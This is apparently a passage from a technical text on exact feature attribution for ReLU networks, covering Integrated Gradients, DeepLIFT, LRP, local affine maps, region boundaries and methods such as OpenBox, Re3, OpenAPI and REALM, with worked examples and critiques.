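1. Compute each first-layer unit's sum at the two ends of the line. The sum changes at a constant rate in between, so if it goes from q to r and changes sign, it is zero at α = −q/(r − q).
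2. Sort these crossing points and cut the line there. Within each piece, the first layer is affine, so the sums in the second layer also change at a constant rate.
3. Repeat the calculation for the next layer on each piece, cutting it further where necessary, and continue to the output.
4. Compute the gradient at the middle of each final piece. It is constant throughout the piece, so multiplying it by the change in each feature across the piece gives that piece's exact credit. Adding up the pieces gives Integrated Gradients.

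In the running example, the first unit's sum goes from −1 to 2, so it crosses zero 1/3 of the way along the line. The number of pieces can grow as d^L for L layers of d units, but most units don't switch along a given line. ExactLine often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) describes a similar algorithm that moves along the line from one boundary to the next.

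Sotoudeh and Thakur used the exact values to measure the error of the usual approximation. They computed attributions for three networks on the CIFAR10 test images, which are small photographs, using a black image as the reference. The second column below shows the average relative error when the approximation uses enough steps for its total to pass the recommended check. The last two columns show the average number of steps needed to bring the error within 5%, excluding images that needed more than 1,000.

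| Network | Error when the total passes | Pieces in the exact calculation | Steps, standard sum | Steps, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 24% | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 45% | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

So passing the check was poor evidence that the attribution was accurate. But an accurate approximation needed far fewer gradients than the exact calculation, because many neighbouring pieces have similar gradients. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest running ExactLine on test data to find how many steps a network needs, then using that many in practice. They also recommend the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, though it was less accurate on some images.

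*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) instead chooses where to place the steps, using an error bound based on how fast the gradient changes. The derivation assumes a smooth gradient, so it doesn't strictly apply to a ReLU network, whose gradient changes only in jumps.

The number of steps needed still varies a lot. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) found 64 steps sufficient for an image network, by comparison with a 512-step run. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 steps for most references on a language model and 2,048 for the rest.

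### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Two older methods avoid the integral by passing credit backwards through the layers once. DeepSHAP builds on one of them, DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the same multipliers, the change in each unit's output divided by the change in its input sum. Its contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

For the running example, DeepLIFT therefore gives (14/3, 1/3), exactly the same result as DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients. The first unit is on for 2/3 of the straight path, and its DeepLIFT multiplier is also 2/3. With one hidden layer, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients always agree because each unit's sum changes at a constant rate along the path. With more layers they can differ, because the average of a product of slopes isn't generally the product of their averages.

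DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative inputs to each unit separately and averages over the order in which they are added. Shrikumar and colleagues present it as a better approximation to Shapley values. For min(x1, x2), it gives each feature half the credit, as Shapley's rule does. But in the running example it gives (4.17, 0.83), which is further from the Shapley values of (4.5, 0.5) than the Rescale result is. Rescale makes errors on both units, and these partly cancel. RevealCancel divides the second unit's output correctly but makes the same error as Rescale on the first, so nothing offsets that error.

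Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, needs no reference input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output itself as the "relevance" and share it out among the units one layer back, then repeat. The basic rule gives each input i to unit j a share in proportion to what it adds to that unit's sum:

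Ri←j = Rj · (ai·wij / zj)

Here ai is the value of input i, wij is its weight, zj is the unit's sum including the bias, and Rj is the relevance to be shared. Each layer's relevance is meant to add up to f(x), but the bias also gets a share, so the features' total can differ from the output. The first unit in the example has relevance 4 and a sum of 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so x1 gets 4, x2 gets 2 and the bias gets −2. Adding the second unit's shares, 2 and −1, gives (6, 1).

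The shares can become very large when zj is near zero. The LRP-ε version therefore adds a small number, ε, to the size of the denominator, which absorbs a little more relevance. Another version distributes relevance separately among positive and negative inputs, with adjustable weights. Using only the positive ones changes the example's result to (3.67, 1.33), which still adds up to 5 but no longer shows that x2 lowers the second unit's sum. Bach and colleagues state that many different answers satisfy conservation, and that some of them are meaningless.

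None of these rules requires a derivative, so LRP also works on models with jumps. But both LRP and DeepLIFT depend on how a network is built, as Sundararajan and colleagues object. For example, these two networks have the same output for every input:

- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1) with reference (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's discrepancy is hard to justify if the attribution is meant to explain the function, though it matters less to someone studying the internal calculation.

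### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues show that gradient times input, LRP-ε and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule are the same backward calculation with different slopes at each unit:

| Method | Number used as a unit's slope | Multiplied at the end by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | The actual slope at the input | xi |
| LRP-ε | Output divided by sum | xi |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | Change in output divided by change in sum | xi − x′i |

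A ReLU unit's output divided by its input sum equals its slope, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. So LRP-ε equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, provided that ε is negligible and the biases' shares are not redistributed among the features. Sarpong and Commey list this equivalence only for networks without biases, but both methods give (6, 1) in the running example, which has a bias. Where the equivalence holds, the objection about how the network is built doesn't apply to LRP-ε either, because the gradient depends only on the function.

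Without biases, more of the methods give the same result. LRP-ε equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference, provided that each unit outputs zero when its sum is zero. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every unit's sum by the same number, so no unit switches on or off. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, and Integrated Gradients also gives the same result. For all four methods, the contributions add up to f(x).

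Shapley values can still differ because they evaluate the model at points off that line. For ReLU(x1 − x2) at (2, 1), the four methods give (2, −1), while the Shapley values are (1.5, −0.5). All of them agree when the model is linear and they use the same zero reference.

Outside these cases, the similarities are only approximate. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients usually gave very close results, but that DeepLIFT failed on recurrent networks that multiply units together. LRP-ε, which divides a unit's output by its summed input, failed with sigmoid units because they output 0.5 when that sum is zero. If the sum is 0.01, the division gives about 50, while the unit's slope is about 0.25.

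## Computing the exact weights of a ReLU network at one input

The gradient of a ReLU network at an input contains the weights of the local affine map. A few matrix multiplications give both the weights and the intercept.

### Masks between the weight matrices

Take a network with two hidden layers. W1, W2 and W3 are the weight matrices of the two hidden layers and the output, and b1, b2 and b3 are the biases. To find the local affine map at an input x:

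1. Run x forward through the network.
2. At each hidden layer, record a mask with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Write the masks along the diagonals of two matrices, D1 and D2, that are zero everywhere else.
3. Insert the masks between the weight matrices and multiply. This gives the weights: A = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1.
4. Carry the biases through the same masks. This gives the intercept: c = W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3.

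The output at x is then Ax + c. If the network has several outputs, A has one row for each. Each additional layer adds another mask and matrix to the product.

The running example, 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), has one hidden layer, so A = W2 D1 W1. The rows of W1 are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the hidden biases are −1 and 0, and the output weights are 2 and 1. Both units are on at (2, 1), so the mask D1 is the identity matrix. This gives A = 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1) = (3, 1), and the intercept is 2·(−1) + 1·0 = −2. The formula gives 3·2 + 1 − 2 = 5, which is the network's output.

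Adding a second layer to the same two first-layer units, whose outputs we call h1 and h2, shows what a mask removes. The second-layer units are ReLU(2·h1 + h2 − 4) and ReLU(h2 − h1), and the final output is the first of these plus three times the second. At (2, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the second-layer sums are 1 and −1. The second of these units is off, and its mask entry of 0 removes it and its output weight of 3 from the product. The remaining linear function has weights (3, 1) and intercept −2 − 4 = −6, so the output is 1.

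### Why the map holds throughout the region

The proof goes forward through the network one layer at a time. Suppose the outputs of one layer equal Gx′ + k, an affine function of the input, at every point x′ in the region. This is true at the start, where the outputs are the features themselves.

The next layer's sums, W(Gx′ + k) + b, are also affine in x′. Each ReLU either keeps its sum or replaces it with zero. Every x′ in the region has the same mask D, so the layer's outputs are DWG·x′ + D(Wk + b), which is again affine. Repeating this step up to the output and collecting terms gives A and c. Outside the region, at least one mask entry differs, so the argument fails at that layer.

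*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) gives this proof for a method called Re3 (ReLU Region Reasoning). Chu et al. and Sudjianto et al. had earlier derived equivalent formulas by substituting each layer into the next.

The slopes of an affine function are its weights, so A is the gradient that a backward pass computes. Computing the intercept requires no matrices, because c = f(x) − Ax. In the running example, c = 5 − 7 = −2.

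The order of multiplication greatly affects the amount of computation. For a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 units, and ten outputs, one forward pass takes about 247,000 multiplications. Computing the weights for one class from the output end, as a backward pass does, takes about the same number. Starting from the input end takes about 36.6 million by the formula in Chu and colleagues, but this also gives the weights of every hidden unit's sum, which are needed to find the region's boundaries.

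Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, 2019) compute all of these weights without backward passes. They freeze the masks, which makes the network purely linear, and run it on the zero vector and on the d vectors that have a single 1 and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the first result from each of the others gives the slopes of every unit. In the running example, the frozen network gives −2 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 0) and −1 at (0, 1), so the slopes are 3 and 1. When they used these slopes to train a handwritten-digit network, each training step was about 12 times faster than with a backward pass for every unit.

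### The edge of the region

Within the region, each hidden unit's sum is an affine function of the input. This sum must be at least zero if the unit is on and at most zero if it is off. The region is the set of points that satisfy these inequalities, one for each hidden unit. For the running example at (2, 1), the inequalities are x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. The deeper example adds 3·x1 + x2 − 6 ≥ 0 and 1 − 2·x2 ≤ 0.

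Each inequality cuts the space along a flat surface, so the region is a convex shape with flat sides, called a polytope. Because the region is convex, if a changed input has the same activation pattern as the original, so does every point on the straight line between them.

The inequalities also give the distance to the nearest boundary. Let zj be a unit's sum at x, and let gj be the gradient of that sum with respect to the input. A step of length r changes the sum by at most r·‖gj‖, where ‖gj‖ is the gradient's length, and a step directly along the gradient achieves this maximum. The shortest step that brings the sum to zero therefore has length |zj|/‖gj‖, and the distance to the region's boundary is the smallest of these values:

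ρ(x) = min |zj| / ‖gj‖

In the running example, the distances are 2/√2 = 1.414 for the first unit and 1/√2 = 0.707 for the second, so the nearest boundary is 0.707 away. In a large network, some inequalities are redundant, meaning their surfaces never touch the region. These don't affect the minimum distance, because a straight line from x to such a surface must first cross the region's boundary.

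*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) proves the formula for other ways of measuring a step. If a step is measured by its largest change in any one feature, the divisor is the sum of the absolute slopes. The second unit then gives 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the input stays in the region as long as neither feature changes by more than 0.5. If only one feature changes, it can often move further. For example, with x1 fixed at 2, the map holds for x2 from −1 to 2.

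A similar calculation can find the smallest change that alters a decision. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose output in the running example is above 4. Under the local map, the output falls to 4 at a distance of (5 − 4)/√10 = 0.316, at the point (1.7, 0.9). This is closer than the region's boundary, so no smaller change could reverse the approval. If the threshold were 2, the same formula would give 0.949, which is farther than the boundary. The map would then show only that changes smaller than 0.707, the distance to the boundary, do not alter the decision.

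For ordinary trained networks, these distances can be tiny. Lee and colleagues measured them on 10,000 test images of handwritten digits and found a median of 0.0006 and a maximum of 0.0091. Training the network to keep its boundaries away from the data raised the median to 0.0092 while accuracy stayed at 98%, or to 0.0297 with accuracy at 97%. The distances are lower bounds on how far the slopes stay constant, because two neighbouring activation regions can share an affine map.

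### The divisor in Re3's formula

Barua and colleagues use a distance to the nearest boundary to decide how far a user can change an input before the local map stops applying. Their published formula divides each unit's sum by the length of that unit's weight vector. This is correct for the first layer, whose weights act directly on the features. A deeper unit's weights act on the previous layer's outputs, so dividing by their length gives a distance in the space of those outputs, not in the input space. The correct divisor is the length of the gradient of the unit's sum with respect to the input.

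The deeper example shows the difference at (2, 1):

| Unit | Sum | Gradient with respect to the input | Correct distance | Re3's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, first unit | 2 | (1, 1) | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| First layer, second unit | 1 | (1, −1) | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Second layer, first unit | 1 | (3, 1) | 0.316 | 0.447 |
| Second layer, second unit | −1 | (0, −2) | 0.5 | 0.707 |

Re3's formula gives a distance of 0.447 to the nearest boundary, which is 41% too large. A step of 0.4 towards lower values of both features, from (2, 1) to about (1.62, 0.87), is shorter than that but still switches off the second layer's first unit. The network then outputs 0, while the local map gives −0.26. In other networks the formula can underestimate the distance, for example when a unit has large weights on earlier units that are off.

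Barua and colleagues report a median distance of 0.145 for a network with two hidden layers and 0.109 for one with three, on standardised measurements of iris flowers. If their code follows the printed formula, these figures and the "safe ranges" based on them are unreliable, though the results for a single hidden layer are unaffected. They couldn't have found the problem from their validity curves, because they drew these by counting the inputs whose calculated distance exceeds a given step, without checking activation patterns after an actual step.

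### OpenBox, unwrapping and Re3

Researchers had used the gradient of a class score to explain image classifiers since at least 2013. OpenBox, which Chu and colleagues published in 2018, was the first explanation method built on the whole local map, including its intercept and the region where it holds. They required an explanation to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning similar for similar inputs. OpenBox gives the same weights for every input in a region, but it can't guarantee similar weights for close inputs in different regions.

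For each training input, OpenBox computes the activation pattern and, if the pattern is new, stores the corresponding affine map and inequalities. It handles later inputs the same way, reusing the stored map when the pattern is already known. The method also covers other piecewise-linear activation functions, for which each unit has the slope and intercept of the piece it is on instead of a 1 or a 0.

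An OpenBox explanation has two parts. The weights of the local map, which Chu and colleagues call decision features, describe how the network scores inputs in the region. The weights in the region's inequalities, which they call polytope boundary features, describe why the input is in that region. In the running example, the decision features are (3, 1), and one set of boundary features is (1, −1), because the second unit is on only when x1 is at least x2. Most later methods leave out the boundary features, although the input's position relative to the boundaries determines which weights apply.

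Exact weights can still be hard to read. For a network that distinguished photographs of coats from pullovers, the weights formed a cluttered pattern. Chu and colleagues then trained a second network with constraints that favoured sparse, non-negative weights. Its local weights clearly highlighted the collar of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover, and its test accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 86.8% for the first. But the clearer weights describe only the second network, so they wouldn't help someone who has to explain the first.

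Sudjianto and colleagues call the same procedure "unwrapping", and use the collected maps to diagnose the network as well as to explain single outputs. For each region, they report how many training cases it contains and how well its map predicts them. In one test, a network learned to separate two concentric rings of points. Its most populated region contained 62 training points. That region's map had an AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.74 on its own points but 0.50 on the whole training set, so it is almost useless as a description of the whole classifier.

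Sudjianto and colleagues also plot a feature's weights across many regions. If the weight is positive in all of them, raising the feature raises the output wherever the data lie. If the sign varies, the feature has a nonlinear effect or interacts with other features. Some regions contain only one training case, so little data supports their weights, even though the weights are exact. They treat such regions as a sign of overfitting.

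Re3 computes the map for each input separately and also shows which units are on and how much passes through each connection. Barua and colleagues present this as an advantage over OpenBox, which they describe as analysing every linear region. That overstates the difference, since OpenBox also starts from individual inputs and stores only the regions those inputs fall in.

They also offer "exact what-if analysis", in which a developer changes a feature and computes the new output with the affine map. The result is exact only while the input stays in its region. For a single proposed change, it's simpler to run the network on the new input, which gives the right output in any region. The map is more useful for finding the smallest change that would reach a given output, as in the lending example.

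### From logits to probabilities

The local map gives logits, but a classifier's users usually see probabilities. The softmax function converts one into the other by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the total. If pc is the probability of class c and Ac is that class's row of weights, the gradient of the probability is

∇pc = pc · (Ac − Σ pk·Ak)

where the sum runs over all classes. With two classes, this simplifies to p(1 − p) times the difference between their weights.

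This gradient is exact at the input, but it changes as soon as the input moves, even within one region. Suppose the running example's output is the logit for one class and the other class's logit is always 0. At (2, 1) the logit is 5 and the probability is 0.993. The slopes of the probability are 0.020 for x1 and 0.007 for x2. Going by these slopes, lowering x1 from 2 to 1 would reduce the probability to 0.973. But the logit falls by exactly 3, to 2, and the probability falls to 0.881.

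Barua and colleagues multiply these slopes by the feature values to get contributions to the probability, and say that the calculation involves no approximation. The derivative is exact, but the contributions describe a curved function only to first order. In this example the contributions are 0.040 and 0.007, which add up to 0.047, while the probability is 0.993. The contributions also shrink towards zero as the network becomes more confident, regardless of how the features affected that confidence.

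Users can avoid the problem by changing the logits first and applying the softmax afterwards, which is exact within the region. They can also explain the log-odds, ln(pc/pk), which equal the difference between two logits and are therefore affine:

ln(pc/pk) = (Ac − Ak)·x + cc − ck

The differences between the classes' weights matter even to someone who only wants the direction of an effect. If a feature has a weight of 3 for one class and 4 for another, raising it increases both logits but makes the first class less likely relative to the second. The first class's weights alone would suggest that raising the feature makes that class more likely.

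### What to do with the intercept

Gradient times input leaves the intercept out of the attribution. People can usually ignore the intercept in an ordinary linear model because it is the same for every case. In a ReLU network, it depends on the features, because they determine the region and the intercept differs between regions. In the running example, it is −2 in the right-hand wedge and 0 in the bottom one.

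The intercept can account for much of the prediction. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, in which the intercept alone classified more than 30% of test images correctly, compared with 1% for guessing. The review concludes that researchers should look for ways to divide the intercept among the features.

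Subtracting the output at a reference in the same region cancels the intercept, because both outputs contain it. If the reference lies in another region, the two intercepts generally differ, and that difference has to be explained separately. The intercept also depends on where each feature's zero is. If we measure the features of the running example from (1.5, 0.5), the weights are still 3 and 1, but the intercept becomes 3, which is the network's output at that point.

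This makes it risky to rank the intercept alongside the features, as Sudjianto and colleagues do. Their "joint importance" sums squared weights over the regions, including the intercept as another weight. Shifting a feature's zero point changes the intercept's share, and measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies the squared weight for income by a million.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, trace the intercept back to the biases inside the network. In a ReLU network, the output is exactly

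f(x) = Σ xi · ∂f/∂xi + Σ bj · ∂f/∂bj

where the second sum covers every bias, including the one at the output. In the deeper example, the first-layer bias of −1 contributes −2 and the second-layer bias of −4 contributes −4, for a total of −6. Layers that rescale their inputs, such as batch normalisation, also act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that these were often much larger than the explicit ones.

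They argue that some such addition is unavoidable. An affine function of d features has d + 1 numbers, so a list of d numbers can't describe it completely. No attribution with one number per feature can stay constant throughout a region and also determine the output when combined with the input. (Strictly, the count doesn't rule out artificial schemes that interleave the digits of two numbers to make one, but nobody would use these as explanations.)

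As an illustration, Srinivas and Fleuret use a function with slopes (1, 3) near the origin and (3, 1) further out. With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives x2 more credit at (1.5, 1.5) and x1 more credit at (4, 4), although the slopes are (3, 1) at both points. They call this counter-intuitive. It is less counter-intuitive if we distinguish effects from contributions, since a contribution covers the whole change from the reference and so should vary within a region.

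The function determines the total contribution of the biases, but how much each bias contributes depends on how the network is built. For example, the networks 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 1) compute the same function. At x = 2, both have slope 0 and intercept 1, but the intercept comes from the output bias in the first network and from the bias of the hidden unit ReLU(x − 1) in the second.

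For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret turn the decomposition into a single heat map called FullGrad. A convolutional layer applies the same bias at many positions, so its contributions form a small picture. FullGrad takes the absolute values, rescales each picture to a common range, enlarges it to the size of the image and adds the pictures. The result is no longer exact because it loses the signs and relative sizes of the contributions. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* points out that the implementation also drops the biases of the fully connected layers.

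### Recovering the weights from queries

Someone without access to the network's parameters can still find the local weights if they know that the model is piecewise linear and can see its precise output probabilities. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this called OpenAPI. An API is an interface that lets outsiders send inputs to a model and receive its outputs.

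OpenAPI relies on the log-odds being affine within a region. For a pair of classes, the unknowns are d weight differences and one intercept difference. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 queries in the same region are enough to solve for them. However, d + 1 equations almost always have a solution even when the points come from different regions, so finding a solution doesn't show that the points share a region.

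Suppose the running example's output is the log-odds, and someone queries (2, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The outputs are 5, 8 and 4, which the function 3·x1 + 2·x2 − 3 fits exactly. But its second weight is 2 when it should be 1, because (1, 2) is on the other side of the diagonal crease from the other two points. The three equations alone are not enough to detect this error.

OpenAPI therefore makes one extra query and checks whether all d + 2 equations agree. At (2, 0), the fitted function gives 3 but the network gives 4, so the test fails. The method then halves the size of the cube it samples from and starts again. In a cube that extends 0.5 in each direction, it might query (2.5, 1), (2, 1.5) and (1.75, 0.75) as well as the input, and get 6.5, 5.5, 4 and 5. The function 3·x1 + x2 − 2 fits all four.

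Cong and colleagues prove that if the points are random and all the equations agree, the solution is the correct local map with probability 1. A point from a region with a different map would satisfy the same equation only if it fell exactly on the surface where the two maps are equal, and a random point has probability 0 of landing there. LIME has no such check, so its samples can cross a boundary undetected.

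In tests on images with 784 pixels, OpenAPI needed about ten or eleven rounds on average to explain a ReLU network. Each round uses 785 new queries, so one explanation takes roughly 8,000 queries. That is feasible for a researcher but may be expensive or conspicuous for an outsider using a commercial service.

The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. When a probability is very close to 1, small changes in the logits barely affect it, and very small cubes make the equations numerically unstable. Rounding by the service would cause similar problems. If the true log-odds are 5 and the service reports a probability of 0.993, the log-odds appear to be 4.95, and equations with errors of that size won't agree in any cube. OpenAPI can't be used with a service that returns only the predicted class, because it needs the probabilities.

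Even with perfect precision, OpenAPI recovers only the differences between the classes' weights, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. To explain a class, Cong and colleagues average its differences from all the others. If there are ten classes and only one plausible alternative, this average counts that alternative and each of the eight improbable classes equally. The difference from the plausible alternative alone therefore often better explains why the model predicted one class over another.

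## How far exact extraction reaches: many regions, large networks and smooth activations

Someone who has a ReLU network's weights can find the local map for one class at one input with about as much computation as running the network twice, however many regions the network has. A rejected applicant needs only that one map. An auditor may want the maps for every past applicant, and a regulator checking how the network could treat any future applicant needs the maps for every region. These three tasks require vastly different amounts of computation.

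A dataset needs at most one map per case. Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on several networks, including one with 784 inputs and hidden layers of eight and two units. By their formulas, finding the patterns of all 8,000 training images and computing a map for each of the 78 different patterns takes about 52 million multiplications. If every image had its own pattern, it would take about 176 million, which is still very little for a modern computer.

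Listing every map is much harder because nobody knows in advance which patterns occur. A network with 100 hidden units has 2^100 conceivable patterns, about 10^30. Checking whether a pattern occurs means finding out whether any input satisfies 100 inequalities at once.

### How many regions there are

The number of inputs limits how many activation patterns can occur. With two inputs, each unit in a single hidden layer splits the input plane along one line, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, each with one pattern. With 100 or more inputs, all 2^100 patterns of those 100 units are possible.

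For deeper networks, *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) cites an upper bound that grows as n^(pL), where n is the width of the widest hidden layer, p is the number of inputs and L is the number of hidden layers. The bound is useful only when there are few inputs. For a network with 57 inputs and hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 units, it gives 16^171, but the 28 hidden units can have at most 2^28 patterns, about 268 million.

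Typical networks have far fewer regions than the worst case. Hanin and Rolnick proved that a network with n units, d inputs and random initial weights has, on average, at most roughly n^d activation regions, whatever its depth. The trained networks in their experiments behaved similarly.

Reported counts are usually smaller still, because they cover only the regions that contain data. Chu and colleagues found 78 of the 2^10 = 1,024 conceivable patterns in the image network. A network with 22 hidden units and two inputs used 266 of about 4.2 million. Chu and colleagues explain the gap by saying that later layers depend on earlier ones, but the number of images matters too. If the eight first-layer units of the image network have linearly independent weights, and pixels can take any value, that layer alone produces all 256 of its patterns. So the network probably has many regions that none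 of the 8,000 images fell in.

Barua and colleagues counted the regions that training data occupied in three sizes of network:

| Dataset | Training cases (approx.) | One layer (8 units) | Two layers (8, 4) | Three layers (16, 8, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 120 | 12 | 17 | 35 |
| Seeds | 170 | 26 | 33 | 52 |
| Phone sensors | 25,600 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 |
| Diabetes survey | 203,000 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 |
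| Spambase | 3,700 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 |

They attribute the growth to depth, but the three-layer network also has a first layer twice as wide, so the table doesn't show how much of the growth is due to depth.

On Spambase, a collection of emails, the three-layer network has fewer than two training emails per region on average. The test emails fell in 507 regions, and 235 of these contained no training email. A list of maps stored from the training emails would therefore lack the map needed for many new emails, although computing a missing map is easy.

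Region counts are more extreme for images. Networks that classified handwritten digits from raw pixels had 9,921 to 9,996 regions, nearly one per image. When Barua and colleagues used convolutional layers to reduce each image to 128 features, the count fell to between 3,227 and 6,623. But they applied Re3 only to the layers after that step, so the exact weights are for the 128 learned features, not the pixels.

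### Describing many regions at once

A decision tree can represent every region of a piecewise-linear network. RENTT, the method from Monke and colleagues, converts a network into a tree that gives the same output for every input. Each node tests which linear piece a hidden unit is on, and each leaf holds the affine map for one activation pattern.

The two-layer example from the previous section has four hidden units, so a full tree would have 16 leaves, but only nine can occur. For instance, if both first-layer units are off, their outputs are zero and the second-layer sums are fixed at −4 and 0, so the tree needs no further tests. The nine leaves hold seven different functions, because three of the leaves always output zero.

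The tree grows quickly with the number of units, and a full tree for the 28-unit Spambase network would have 268 million leaves. Each leaf would store 57 weights and an intercept for each of two classes, so the leaves alone would take about 125 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The 1,981 leaves that the training emails reach would fit in a megabyte. Monke and colleagues designed RENTT to use less time and memory than existing conversions and report that it does, but they say that image tasks may still be too large.

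RENTT's tree is exact but not easy to read, because its nodes test weighted sums of many features, whereas an ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time (for example, whether income exceeds $50,000). Monke and colleagues therefore use the tree mainly to calculate feature importance for single cases, groups of cases or the whole dataset.

TropEx, which Trimmel and colleagues published in 2021, uses a different way of writing the network. Any ReLU network is the difference between two functions, each of which takes the largest of a list of affine functions. The running example needs only one list:

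f(x1, x2) = max(0, 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2, x1 − x2, 3·x1 + x2 − 2)

Each term is the local map in one of the four wedges. At (2, 1) the terms are 0, 4, 1 and 5, and the output is the largest, 5. Every term TropEx extracts is exact in its own region, but Barua and colleagues note that such methods work poorly when a network has a huge number of regions.

### Every map within a chosen range

In *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, Dethise and Canini find every local map within a range of inputs that the user chooses. They translate the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each hidden unit gets one such variable. If it is 1, the unit's output must equal its weighted sum, and if it is 0, the output must be zero.

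A standard solver then looks for any input in the range that satisfies the constraints. Its solution gives one activation pattern, which determines a map and the region where it holds. The method excludes that pattern and reruns the solver, repeating this until no solutions remain. For the running example, with x1 between 1.5 and 3 and x2 between 0 and 2, it would find two patterns. The map is 3·x1 + x2 − 2 below the diagonal and 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2 above it. Within the range, the maps and their boundaries are exact up to the solver's precision of 10^−8.

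Dethise and Canini applied this to Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of a video stream from 25 measurements. They fixed 23 of these at their average values and varied the other two, the amount of video already loaded and the connection speed. As conditions improved, the network went from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second and never chose the available setting of 1,200. A single local map couldn't have shown this gap. But the network might choose 1,200 when the other 23 measurements aren't at their averages.

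They also trained a network on a function that uses different features in each quarter of its range. In several places, a feature the true function ignores had a larger weight than one it uses. These weights are exact, so the error is in what the network learned.

All their examples took between seconds and a few minutes. But the solver's running time has no upper limit, and they found that a network's size doesn't predict it well. They say the method isn't applicable to computer vision or language models.

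### Keeping some paths or merging regions

An exact map can also be too detailed for one input, because it combines everything the active units do. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) splits the map into paths. The simplest path goes through one unit in each hidden layer, and its weights are the product of the weights along the path.

In the two-layer example at (2, 1), two paths are active. The path through the first unit gives 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2, and the path through the second gives x1 − x2. Adding these to the second-layer bias of −4 gives the exact map, 3·x1 + x2 − 6.

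Lim and colleagues then keep only some paths. Their algorithm works backwards from the output and selects the units in each layer that most favour the chosen class over the others. For a photograph of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another an ear. When the network misclassified a photograph of a mantis as a prison, the paths supporting "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars.

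Each path's term is exact, but the selected paths generally don't add up to the output, and their weights can differ from the network's. In one region of a small example from Lim and colleagues, the network's output is −2·x1 + 5, which is the sum of x2 − x1 from one path, 4 − x1 − x2 from another, and 1 from the biases. At (1, 4) the first path gives 3 and the second gives −1. They keep only the first, because it supports the predicted class, and conclude that x2 contributes positively. But x2 cancels out of the full sum, so changing it slightly has no effect on the output.

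They consider the full map inconsistent because it mixes evidence for and against the prediction. The network used both, however, so a user who sees only the supporting path gets a one-sided account. That may be acceptable for finding what misled the network about the mantis, but not for predicting what a change would do.

REALM gives up exactness for the original network to get fewer regions. Cheng and colleagues train a "student" network with a single wide hidden layer to imitate the original. They group the student's activation patterns into a chosen number of clusters and fit a new linear model to each. Another linear model explains why an input belongs to its cluster. For images, all these models act on learned features instead of pixels.

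The loss of accuracy comes mostly from merging regions. On a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, the typical error (RMSE) was 89.5 for the teacher, 90.4 for the student, 142.3 for REALM and 203.5 for a single linear model. On California house prices, the error was 0.515 for the teacher, 0.525 for the student and 0.608 for REALM, even though REALM used 150 clusters.

These figures measure errors against the true values, so they don't show how closely REALM follows the original network on individual cases. REALM's weights describe REALM itself well, particularly when one cluster dominates the prediction, so an organisation could deploy REALM in place of the original network. If it keeps the original, REALM is a surrogate and has the same basic problem as LIME.

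### Small regions and larger changes

To see how far the local map can be used to answer what-if questions, Barua and colleagues calculated what share of the Iris test flowers are certain to stay in their region after a step of a given size in any direction. With one hidden layer, only eight of 30 flowers (26.7%) were certain to stay after a step of 0.5. The measurements are standardised, so this step is half a standard deviation if only one feature changes.

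The reported figures are 23.3% for two hidden layers and 6.7% for three. The divisor error described in the previous section affects both, so only the single-layer figure is reliable. All the figures also assume a step in the worst direction.

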